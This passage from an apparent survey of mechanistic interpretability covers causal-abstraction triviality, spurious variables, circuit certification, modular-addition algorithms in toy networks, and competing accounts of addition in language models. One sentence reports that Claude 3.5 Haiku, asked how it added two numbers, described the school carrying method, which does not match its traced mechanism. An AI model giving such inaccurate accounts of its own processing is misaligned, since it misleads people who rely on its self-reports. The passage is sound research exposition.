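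Their thought experiment uses an absurd rule of grammar, in which a man takes "is" and a woman takes "are". Imagine a model that uses the number of the subject correctly and also has a spare neuron that records gender but connects to nothing. Let the spare neuron be −2 for a man and +2 for a woman. Let the model's number direction be −1 for a singular subject, and suppose that the model outputs "are" whenever this value is positive. Then the states are

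$$h_{\text{man}} = (-2,\,-1), \qquad h_{\text{woman}} = (2,\,-1)$$

Now swap only the component that lies along the diagonal between the two axes, taking it from the sentence about a woman and putting it into the sentence about a man. This adds 2 to both coordinates:

$$h^* = (-2,\,-1) + (2,\,2) = (0,\,1)$$

The second value is now positive, so the model outputs "are". The swap appears to show that gender controls the verb, although the model never reads the spare neuron.

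*Parasite Features* reports the same effect in Pythia-1B, a real model with no added neuron. That case wouldn't fool anyone, because the model doesn't follow the absurd rule on ordinary sentences. A second case is more worrying because the proposed algorithm is sensible. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with over 99% accuracy, and a natural hypothesis is that it stores whether to carry a one. If so, replacing the stored value for 27 + 64 (carry) with the one for 18 + 11 (no carry) should change the answer from 91 to 81.

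Rotations failed to find such a variable. The swaps worked when the researchers also let a linear map stretch and skew just two of the rotated coordinates. But the inputs separated along one direction, and the outputs changed along a perpendicular one. For genuine number agreement in Pythia-1B, the two directions lined up. Removing the two-dimensional space from Llama only lowered its addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%, though other parts of the model might have compensated. The researchers could also use the carry information to shift answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do.

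The carry variable is therefore causally relevant, but it probably doesn't play the causal role its name suggests. *Parasite Features* proves that such a linear map exists whenever the two groups of inputs are far enough apart and tightly enough clustered. A version with stricter conditions covers plain rotations.

### What a finite experiment can settle

A perfect score always comes from a limited number of trials, and more trials help only if they can tell the rival hypotheses apart. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, turned this into a formula. Let $D^*$ be the average evidence per trial against the closest mechanism that would make the claim false, given the best choice of experiments. To establish the claim with an error rate of at most $\alpha$, an experimenter needs on average at least

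$$\frac{\log(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

trials. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $D^* = 0.01$, for example, this is about 300. If $D^* = 0$, no number of trials is enough.

Their simplest example is a pair of tiny networks with the same inputs and outputs, one with loops and one without. Observing only the input and the output after a fixed delay gives no evidence about which network is which. Recording a single internal unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Whether two mechanisms can be distinguished can therefore depend on what an observer is able to measure.

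He and colleagues also asked how many attention heads it takes to carry a model's answer from one prompt to another. They compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture that differed from one another only in their random starting point. All six were at least 98.9% accurate on sentences like those about Mary and John. To succeed in more than 90% of swaps, GPT-2 small needed three heads and the others needed two.

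In seven newer models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, they registered 223 claims about circuits in advance, such as "at most two heads suffice", and certified 220 of them. They also showed that a formal procedure is worthwhile, because reading the result off 100 prompts led to accepting claims that were false by half a percentage point 38% of the time.

This is good evidence that researchers can settle some claims about mechanisms to a stated standard. But these claims are about how many heads suffice, and two models could run different algorithms with the same number of heads. If two algorithms predict the same result for every experiment researchers can perform, then $D^*$ is zero for the claim that the network runs one and not the other.

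### Restricting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only simple maps. The theorem about unrestricted maps then no longer applies, and the restriction rules out most of the perfect scores from random networks. There is also an independent reason for the restriction, which is that later layers can easily read a variable that lies along a direction, whereas one that takes an eight-layer network to extract may be of no use to the rest of the model.

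But the restriction doesn't narrow the candidates to one algorithm. Several algorithms fit the XOR networks even when variables had to match groups of neurons, and linear maps found the false carry variable. The restriction may also exclude real structure, and we can't use a method that assumes linear encoding to show that the encoding is linear. Sutter and colleagues recommend deciding case by case, which amounts to requiring independent evidence about how the model encodes the variable.

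### Preferring the shortest description

Another response is to let any map compete but to charge for its length. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle, and Elena Voita and Ivan Titov applied it to probes in 2020. For an algorithm $A$ and an alignment map $\varphi$, we would choose the pair with the smallest total

$$L(A) + L(\varphi) + L(\text{errors} \mid A, \varphi)$$

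where $L$ is the length of a description. The last term is the cost of listing the cases that the algorithm gets wrong.

This criterion works well against the lookup table in the sketch of the theorem. With 1,000 prompts there are 999,000 ways to choose a base and a different source, and the table may need an entry for each. Describing one direction in a 1,000-dimensional space takes about 1,000 numbers, however many prompts there are. The criterion also explains what is wrong with Putnam's rock, whose mapping is at least as long as the history it describes.

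Simplicity is much less useful against spurious pathways. In the example about gender and verbs, the false variable is a single direction, so its description is as short as that of a real one. Length also depends on which operations count as basic. The two formulas for XOR each need several gates if we allow only "and", "or" and "not", but one gate is enough if XOR is basic. In the small networks, simplicity did not single out one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* asks whether we should dismiss an entirely different account of a network because it uses one more node than another. A small difference in length seems a weak reason to believe that one algorithm is real and the other is not.

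### Comparing classes of interpretations

A more modest aim is to identify a group of explanations that we can't tell apart with the evidence we have. *Position*, a paper on causal claims in interpretability (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), compares this with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Which explanations we can distinguish depends on what we can do to the system, so a new kind of experiment may split a group that earlier experiments could not.

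In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) test whether two models share an interpretation without specifying what it is. They make variants of one model by altering components that don't affect the behaviour, which should leave its interpretation unchanged. They then check whether each variant's activations are more similar to the original model's than to the second model's. The score is 0 if the original is always closer and 1 if it is closer only half the time, in which case the two models count as equivalent.

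They tested the method on transformers that check whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six solutions in RASP, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 models from each. Pairs of models with the same solution scored high. Pairs with different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting model and a counting model averaged 0.01, so the score also reflects how different two algorithms are.

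For sentences about Mary and John, the average score was 0.73 between GPT-2 models and 0.92 between Pythia models, but only 0.13 between models from different families. This agrees with earlier studies that found different circuits in the two families. If the method is right, researchers could study a 160-million-parameter Pythia model and apply the results to one with 2.8 billion parameters.

The method still depends on choices that the triviality arguments call into question. To make the variants, someone has to know which components are irrelevant, and a network may have several adequate circuits. The comparison is also restricted to how well a linear function turns one model's activations into the other's. Without some such restriction, every network that solves a task would count as implementing every algorithm for it, and all algorithms for the task would be equivalent. A high score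 shows that two models work alike, but someone has to interpret one of them to learn how.

For many purposes, it is enough to identify a group of algorithms that fit the network. If all of them would fail in the same way on long inputs, an engineer who wants to prevent the failure doesn't have to choose between them.

### Generalisation as the test of an explanation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and keep the generous definition. They think even a contrived map gives real control, because it specifies how to change the network so that the network behaves as the algorithm would. They can't see what more we could want from an explanation of one fixed set of inputs and outputs in one network at one moment. But they think some true claims of implementation don't explain much.

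We see a small sample of a model's behaviour and almost always want to know what it will do elsewhere, or after more training. Tasks are open-ended too. Suppose a child judges correctly whether two pairs of shapes and faces show the same relation, and we say that she compares each pair and then compares the results. We would then expect her to succeed with arrows that point up or down, if she can tell them apart. If she fails, we should conclude that she was not judging sameness in general. On this view, an algorithm explains a competence to the extent that it helps predict behaviour in new circumstances.

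The learned map that gave random models perfect scores does badly on this test, since it failed on new names. The alignment in the randomly initialised version of Alpaca also failed, unlike the one in the trained model.

Huang and colleagues (2025), whose work Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss, provide more direct evidence. One of their tasks is the price question that Alpaca answered, but with prices in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. Using only linear maps, they showed that locating the variables of an algorithm helps to predict how a model will behave on such variants, including some on which other prediction methods can fail. Roughly, the model answers correctly when it has fitted the new input into the algorithm it already uses. If the variable that should record whether the price is above the lower bound doesn't respond to lira as it did to dollars, the answer may be wrong.

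This matters because it concerns what the model does without intervention. High interchange intervention accuracy on new examples of the same kind is a weaker result. The false carry variable in Llama achieved it on sums the researchers had held out from training. It would be informative to know whether that variable could predict which unfamiliar sums the model gets wrong, since a direction that plays no part in the model's addition should be of little help.

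Testing algorithms on new inputs has limits. XOR has only four possible inputs, so there are no new ones that could distinguish between the rival algorithms. In this case we can either look at further training and the effects of noise, or accept that nothing about the network's behaviour favours one algorithm. The test also covers only the new inputs somebody thought to try. An algorithm that carries over from dollars to lira may fail on prices written out in words, so good generalisation gives more support for predicting the network's behaviour than for guaranteeing it.

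Even so, this is the best of the four replies, because a contrived map doesn't meet its requirement merely by existing. It also gives a reason for the other preferences, since simple maps and short algorithms are worth favouring if they tend to predict new behaviour better. Where they don't, we can drop those preferences.

### Features and circuits have the same problem

Describing networks only by their features and circuits, rather than by algorithms, would not avoid the problem that the triviality arguments raise, because those descriptions are underdetermined too.

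Joshi and colleagues stress that a sparse autoencoder's set of features isn't necessarily unique, even if every feature is easy to interpret. Proofs about this kind of learning show that data alone can't determine the underlying variables without extra assumptions. Labels don't show that the set is unique either, because researchers usually score a label by how well it predicts when the feature is active on new text, and such scores can be high even for random structure.

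Extra information can help. Joshi and colleagues describe an autoencoder that learns from pairs of examples that differ in some concepts. Under suitable assumptions, it recovers the concepts that vary, up to their order and scale. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it can't separate them. Alignment maps have the same limitation, because their results also depend on which differences the researchers could observe or produce.

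Circuits aren't generally unique either. The XOR network had 85 perfect circuits before anyone assigned roles to its neurons. In a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits for their part of the computation.

A circuit can be unique if researchers set a precise enough standard. In each of the five relatives of GPT-2 small, He and colleagues found that exactly one pair of the 144 heads carried the answer in more than 90% of swaps. When they raised the threshold to 95%, some of these models needed three heads. The weights hadn't changed, and neither threshold is more correct. Anyone who rejects algorithms because several fit the same network therefore has much the same reason to reject a particular circuit or dictionary of features.

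## Modular addition and group multiplication in small networks

Small networks trained only on arithmetic are the best-understood neural networks. Researchers know the mathematics of the task and can check the network's answer on every possible input. Competing descriptions of what a network does should be easiest to compare in these networks.

### Addition as rotation

Modular addition wraps round at a fixed number, as hours do on a clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and it began to get the rest right only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, a delay known as grokking.

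The method they found in the network also works on a 12-hour clock, where the hours sit 30 degrees apart. To add 9 and 5, the method adds their angles, 270 and 150 degrees. The sum is 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, and 60 degrees is the position of 2.

The network doesn't store angles. It stores each number as a pair of coordinates, the cosine and sine of its angle, so 9 is (0, −1) and 5 is (−0.87, 0.5). Two trigonometric identities give the coordinates of the sum:

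$$\cos(\alpha+\beta) = \cos\alpha\cos\beta - \sin\alpha\sin\beta$$
$$\sin(\alpha+\beta) = \sin\alpha\cos\beta + \cos\alpha\sin\beta$$

For 9 and 5, the results are 0.5 and 0.87, the coordinates of the point at 60 degrees. The network then gives each candidate answer a score of $\cos(\alpha+\beta-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the candidate's angle. The score is 1 for the right answer, 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, and −1 for 8, on the opposite side.

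With 113 numbers on one circle, the right answer would score 1 and some wrong answers would score 0.998, so the network uses five circles at once. Adding one to a number moves its point by 14/113 of a turn on one circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn on the others. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the next number up scores about −2.

Nanda and colleagues tested this account. They found ten directions in the MLP's activations, two for each circle, that closely track the sines and cosines of the sums. A weighted sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variance in the network's 1.4 million output scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

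A second network trained the same way may use different frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which ones it uses. A description of the rotation that leaves out the frequencies covers all such networks, unlike a list of one network's features.

### Averaging instead of adding angles

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that some networks add without rotating anything. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in one they fixed the attention to weight all positions equally, which leaves little more than an average of the two numbers' vectors.

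For 9 and 5, the average is (−0.43, −0.25), a midpoint at 210 degrees and 0.5 from the centre. Other pairs that sum to 2 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, at either 30 or 210 degrees, and doubling either angle gives 60 degrees, the angle for 2. Each answer thus has two opposite slices of the disc, so Zhong and colleagues call this method the *pizza*. They call the rotation method the *clock*.

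Absolute values are enough to double the angle approximately. If the midpoint is $(m_x, m_y)$, a simple version computes

$$u = |m_x| - |m_y|, \qquad v = \frac{|m_x + m_y| - |m_x - m_y|}{\sqrt 2}$$

For 9 and 5, this gives (0.18, 0.35), which points to about 63 degrees. The nearest hour is 2. An MLP can easily compute absolute values, because $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The trained networks use more complicated circuits of the same kind.

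The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle because their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. For example, 8 and 2 have the same midpoint as 7 and 1, although the first pair should give 10 and the second 8.

This weakness shows up in the scores. The pizza's score for a candidate is the clock's score multiplied by $|\cos((\alpha-\beta)/2)|$, which is the midpoint's distance from the centre. For four pairs that sum to 2, the right answer gets these scores:

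| Pair | Angle between the numbers | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 8 and 6 | 60° | 1 | 0.87 |
| 9 and 5 | 120° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 and 4 | 180° | 1 | 0 |

### Telling the two methods apart

Both methods start from numbers represented as points on circles, so a list of the periodic features in the embeddings would be the same for both. We can tell them apart by checking whether the right answer's score depends on the difference between the two inputs.

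To measure this, Zhong and colleagues divided the typical spread of these scores among pairs with the same difference by their spread among all pairs. The result is near 0 if the difference accounts for the variation. It was 0.17 in the network with fixed attention and 0.85 in a standard transformer. They also checked how the output responds to small changes in each input's embedding. In the pizza, the output responds to both inputs alike, whereas in the clock's products the effect of changing one number depends on the other. The responses to the two inputs were 99% similar in the network with fixed attention and 33% similar in the standard transformer.

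The pizza description also predicts which sums the network will get wrong when part of it is removed. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of the fixed-attention network's embeddings, it got 32.8% of the sums right, and its accuracy dropped to zero for certain differences between the inputs. With three circles it reached 91.4%, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. In the standard transformer, accuracy didn't depend on the difference, and three circles were enough for 100%. Someone who knew only the features and the effects of ablating them would know that every circle helped, but would have no reason to expect this pattern of errors.

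A formula can fit output scores well even when a different formula produced them. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that the clock formula explains 81% of the variance in artificial scores made with the pizza formula, and vice versa. The 95% that Nanda and colleagues found is therefore weaker evidence for the clock formula than it would be if the rival formula explained nothing.

### A more general algorithm

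McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that clock and pizza networks carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem.

The exact theorem lets us replace one large sum with several smaller ones. For example, since 12 is 3 times 4, we can find 9 + 5 on the clock from its remainders when divided by 3 and 4. Dividing the sum by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing by 4 also leaves 2, so it must be 2, 6 or 10. The answer is 2, the only number in both sets. Sets like these, whose members are separated by a fixed step, are called *cosets*.

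A wave that rises and falls four times around a 12-hour clock has the same height at 2, 5, 8 and 11, so it can pick out that coset. But the moduli 59 and 113 are prime, so no shorter cycle fits into them exactly. On a 13-hour clock, a wave that rises and falls four times and peaks at 2 is 89% as high at 5 and 12, and 57% as high at 8 and 9. McCracken and colleagues call such a set of numbers an *approximate coset*. In their account, each neuron responds to one of these sets, and the network outputs the number on which the sets overlap most.

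They prove that the number of frequencies required grows only logarithmically with the modulus. For a modulus of 113, their formula implies that four random frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring every wrong answer at least 10% below the right one. The network Nanda and colleagues studied used five frequencies.

McCracken and colleagues trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. In the first layer, the input to most neurons was close to a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second, and replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left the accuracy unchanged. The number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically with the modulus, for both prime and composite moduli. Modulo 66, where exact cosets exist, the networks more often learned frequencies that matched them.

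An MLP with a single hidden layer and no learned embedding is an exception. It uses every available frequency, whose number is about half the modulus. Adding a layer or a learned embedding reduces the number used to a handful, and McCracken and colleagues say they don't know why.

The general algorithm predicts roughly how many frequencies a network will need for a new modulus, which neither the clock nor the pizza formula does on its own. But it doesn't describe how a neuron comes to respond to its approximate coset, so we can't use it to predict that a pizza network with one circle will fail on opposite numbers. The clock and pizza descriptions are therefore still useful, even though the general algorithm unifies them.

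### Whether any network uses the clock

Later in 2025, several of the same researchers (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues) argued in *On the geometry and topology of representations* that the networks Zhong and colleagues called clocks and pizzas work in nearly the same way.

They downloaded one released network of each type and examined the inputs to the MLP's neurons. If attention had already added the angles, all input pairs with the same sum would land on the same point of a circle. In both networks, the points instead filled a disc, as the midpoints between pairs of points on a circle do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. They found similar patterns in hundreds of newly trained networks. They conclude that the clock is possible in theory but "does not occur naturally in practice".

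They also have a theorem that excludes the clock at this stage, but it assumes that each neuron's input is a wave in one number plus a wave in the other. A sum of two such waves contains no product, so the theorem's conclusion follows mostly from its assumption. The measurements are stronger evidence, and they seriously weaken the claim that attention does the multiplication.

They don't show that the two networks are identical throughout, because the output scores still depend on the difference between the inputs to very different degrees. We also can't tell how a network adds from how much its output scores depend on this difference. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, networks that added modulo 31 scored between 0.976 and 0.990 on the measure of how little this difference matters, which is more clock-like than the original clock network. Each of their neurons had separate incoming weights for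 the two numbers. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found little dependence on the difference in networks with such separate inputs, and their explanation doesn't require a clock. These networks keep both positions instead of averaging them, so opposite numbers don't cancel.

"Clock" therefore describes some networks' outputs well, but it may not accurately describe the first steps of their computation. A researcher who relied only on the name could search the attention heads for a multiplication that they don't perform.

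### Multiplying rearrangements

A similar dispute arose over a harder task. A *group* is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a clock hand. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects also form a group. A network trained on this group receives two rearrangements and has to output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in order.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda analyzed such networks using representation theory, which assigns each operation a matrix so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined operation. For example, multiplying the matrices for rotations of 270 and 150 degrees gives the matrix for 60 degrees. On their account, the network converts both inputs into matrices, multiplies them and compares the product with the matrix for every candidate answer. They showed that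 each neuron's weights are built from the entries of such matrices, but they didn't explain how the ReLU units multiply the matrices.

Stander, Yu and colleagues, in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023), studied the same kind of network and found that it uses cosets, such as the set of 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. If the combined rearrangement belongs to a neuron's coset, the neuron's two inputs cancel and it does not activate. Otherwise it can raise the scores of candidates outside the coset, and many such neurons together narrow down the answer.

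Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by changing parts of the network, and the results were consistent with it. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) made the same changes to a network for which the coset account cannot be true and got results in the same direction. The experiments could have refuted the account, but their results support it only weakly.

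Wu and colleagues found a structure that both earlier groups had missed. For rearrangements of four objects, the weights can contain the corners of a tetrahedron, and the matrix for each rearrangement moves these corners onto one another. For five objects, the weights can contain five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A complete circuit has at least one neuron for every ordered pair of points. This structure accounts for both the matrices, which move the points, and the cosets, because all the rearrangements that take a given point to the same place form a coset.

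The rearrangements of five objects have two different representations by four-by-four matrices. The new account also explains why networks learn one of them much more often, even though the matrices are the same size. The smallest suitable set of points has 5 members for the common representation and 10 for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

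### Shorter proofs as evidence of understanding

Wu and colleagues tested their account with a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024). The method proves that a network gets at least a certain share of inputs right. We could prove this by trying every input, which requires no understanding of the network but takes a long time. If we know how the network works, we can deal with many inputs at once and shorten the proof. Wherever our account leaves something unexplained, we have to assume the worst case, which lowers the accuracy we can prove.

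A better explanation should therefore give a shorter proof, a guarantee closer to the true accuracy, or both. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method because it tests an explanation's simplicity and accuracy together.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The single attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. On average, each step up multiplies the attention by about 3.4, so one 40 draws more attention than three 39s. They wrote 102 kinds of proof, including these three:

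| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try all 16.8 million inputs | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the network's paths and check sequences with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use the whole account of attending and copying | 70.2% | 2 million |

The middle proof is about four million times shorter than checking every case and loses less than five percentage points of accuracy. It relies mostly on how the architecture divides into paths and uses only a little of what the researchers learned about the algorithm. Using the rest of what they learned shortened the proof by a further factor of about 16 but lost much more accuracy, so in this case a modest amount of abstraction gave most of the benefit.

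The guarantee weakens because a real network doesn't follow the simplified account exactly. Gross and colleagues found that, among proofs of similar length, the guarantee tended to be stronger for networks that matched the account more closely. When they simplified several matrices separately, each error was small, but they had no short argument that the errors wouldn't reinforce one another, and assuming the worst made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that such an argument often doesn't exist. This is a serious problem for guaranteeing the behavior of networks with many layers.

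Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on rearrangements of five objects. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the account exactly, measures how far the right answer's score is ahead of the others, and calculates how much the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. It counts the real network as correct on an input only if the lead is larger than the possible difference.

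Trying all the inputs took 2.20 seconds on average and showed that the networks were essentially perfect. The proof from the new account took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed 50.4% accuracy on average. The guarantee was near 100% for about half the networks and zero for the rest. Many of the networks with a zero guarantee turned out to depart from the account, for instance because some pairs of points had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without such departures, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

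The proof based on cosets guaranteed nothing for any network. The coset account could still be true, because people have to translate an explanation into a proof and may make needlessly pessimistic assumptions when they do. A poor guarantee is therefore only weak evidence against an account, though a tight one is strong evidence for it. Interventions, by contrast, could give strong evidence against an account but only weak evidence for it.

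### From toy tasks to language models

These experiments show that training can produce a network whose behaviour has a compact mathematical description, and that researchers can use this description to answer questions that they could not answer from a list of features. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports a similar result for another type of network, an image-generating model that did modular addition with pictures of numbers. This model also combined periodic features using trigonometric identities.

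The famous clean examples aren't typical even of this task, though. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained had embeddings that passed their strict test for circles. Among those with two to four layers, between 6% and 12% did. Other networks arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left the analysis of these to future work. Some of the curves may still come from waves.

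The researchers could also draw on existing mathematics, which told them to look for circles, matrices and cosets. Most language tasks, such as judging whether an essay is persuasive, have no comparable theory. The proofs have a similar limit because they need an exact definition of a correct answer, which exists for finding the largest of four numbers but not for writing a harmless reply.

Failures on toy tasks probably carry over to larger models better than successes do. Specialists had access to every weight and every input, yet they proposed incompatible accounts of the same networks, and ordinary interventions didn't distinguish between them. We should expect at least as much difficulty when there are too many inputs to list. The successes are more useful as a source of hypotheses. Researchers have since found periodic number features in language models, but clock and pizza networks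 both have those features, so finding them doesn't yet show how a language model adds.

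## Arithmetic and line breaking in language models

Three research groups have described how language models add small numbers. One group describes the process as a rotation, another as a collection of rules of thumb, and the third as a graph with separate paths for the answer's rough size and its last digit. Another study describes how a model decides where to end a line of text, first in terms of features and then in terms of geometry. In each case, we can check what a list of features would leave out.

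### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three open models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77% and 98% of them right. In GPT-J's residual stream, the vectors for different numbers had patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers, and one direction along which the numbers lie roughly in order. Kantamneni and Tegmark added a period of 100, partly because we count in base 10. On their account, the model encodes a number $a$ with nine quantities:

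$$a, \quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T}, \quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100$$

A circle stretched along a line is a helix, so they call this a generalised helix.

To test it, they ran GPT-J on two sums that differed in the first number. In the second run, they replaced the state at the first number with the helix's approximation of the state from the first run. At the best layer, this raised the score of the first run's answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 when they copied the real state and 6.1 when they used a general-purpose statistical summary with nine dimensions. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so GPT-J probably also represents numbers in other ways.

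They propose that GPT-J adds with the clock method, which earlier researchers had described in small networks. A few attention heads copy both helices to the last position, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later MLPs convert that helix into scores for the answers. Their main evidence is that a helix for the sum describes the state at the last position well, at some layers better than a statistical summary with 27 dimensions.

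This is good evidence about what GPT-J stores, but much weaker evidence about how it adds. In the small networks, the pizza method also ends with the sum's position on a circle, so finding the sum on a circle doesn't show whether the MLPs rotated anything.

### A bag of heuristics

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and two versions of Llama 3. Most of their reported results are for Llama-3-8B on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They used activation patching to find a circuit in which a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where MLPs in the second half of the network produce the answer. When they replaced all activations outside the circuit with their averages, the model kept 96% of its performance, averaged over addition, subtraction, multiplication and division.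 They measured performance by the score of the correct answer on prompts the model got right.

Nikankin and colleagues then found that about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to do the arithmetic. One neuron responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when one of the two numbers being combined falls within a certain range. Each neuron adds a little to the correct answer's score, and together they make it the highest. The researchers call this a "bag of heuristics", and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised answers.

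They matched 91% of the most important neurons to a type of heuristic. The labels are approximate, because a neuron counted as a match if the prompts that activated it most overlapped by more than 60% with those the heuristic covers. They had also chosen the types by looking at the neurons' activity.

### Two paths through 36 + 59

Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to a range of behaviours. In the attribution graph, one path estimates the sum, with a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60" activating a feature for "the sum is near 92". Another path computes the last digit, with a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9"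 activating one for "the sum ends in 5". Together, the two paths favour 95.

Ameisen and colleagues call the features in the middle of each path lookup-table features, and they have an elegant argument for why the model needs an intermediate step. Before a feature applies its threshold, its input is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second. If $f(a,b)$ is this total, then

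$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature that detects a sum of 5 must be active for both pairs on the left, so both terms there are positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the feature also responds to a sum of 4 or 6. Therefore, no feature can detect a sum in one step from the two numbers alone.

The interventions mostly agreed with the graph. When the researchers reversed the features for "ends in 6", the last-digit path weakened and the size path stayed mostly intact. Haiku answered 98, which has the right first digit but ends in 8, the last digit of 9 + 9. If this pattern held, reversing the features for "ends in 9" would give 92, because 6 + 6 is 12, but Haiku answered 91. The graph correctly predicted that the interventions would affect the two paths differently, but not which digit would replace the right one.

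The lookup feature for 6 and 9 also works outside arithmetic. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helps Haiku predict the year 1995, because the year before the journal began ends in 9. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped in the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998. If the features add final digits, the new year should end in 8, so this result is stronger evidence for the feature's role than a drop in accuracy would be. Haiku's own explanation was much less reliable. When asked how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one.

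### Whether the three accounts of addition conflict

| Account | Models | Parts described | Share explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix (Kantamneni and Tegmark) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3.1-8B | nine quantities for each number | 86% of the effect of copying the first number's state, in GPT-J |
| Heuristics (Nikankin and colleagues) | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama-3-8B and 70B | about 200 neurons per layer | 96% for the whole circuit in Llama-3-8B, with 91% of its top neurons labelled |
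| Attribution graph (Lindsey and colleagues) | Claude 3.5 Haiku | groups of transcoder features | no overall share; interventions on one sum mostly agreed |

The percentages measure different things, so we can't rank the accounts by them. Differences between models can't fully explain the disagreement, because the helix and heuristics studies examined two of the same models.

The findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. On the circle with period 10, 95 and 85 fall on the same point, while 94 is 36 degrees away. On the circle with period 100, 95 and 94 are less than 4 degrees apart, while 85 is 36 degrees away. The first circle therefore gives the last digit and the second gives the rough size, much like the two paths in Haiku. A neuron that responds to sums near a particular point on one of these circles is also a heuristic in Nikankin and colleagues' sense.

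Ameisen and colleagues likewise think the helix account complements theirs, and say their features show essentially high- and low-precision versions of the clock method. But they also found important features that the waves in the helix account don't describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95.

A list of features leaves out how the features are related. It has separate entries for "ends in 5" and "ends in 6", but doesn't show that they are neighbours on a circle, or that "ends in 9" is next to "ends in 0". The helix shows these relations, and Kantamneni and Tegmark found that it also predicted the positions of numbers they had left out of the fit.

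The three accounts therefore mostly describe different levels. The helix describes the variables, the heuristics describe which neurons write the answer, and the graph describes how one set of features activates the next. But the accounts conflict on the middle step. The clock method, which rotates one number by the other, applies one rule to every pair of numbers, whereas with heuristics each pair may depend on its own mixture of them, and errors could be uneven across pairs. We can't tell which is right by patching a helix into the input, because lookup features that read from the helix would respond in the same way. The claim that these models use the clock method is the least well supported part of the three accounts.

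### How Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines

Emails, source code and old scanned documents often have a fixed line width. To continue them correctly, a model has to predict when a line will end, although its input is tokens and not an image of the page. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku does this. In one of their examples, the lines hold at most 50 characters and the current one has 42. Adding a space and "tin" would bring it to 46, which fits, but adding a space and "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so Haiku has to start a new line.

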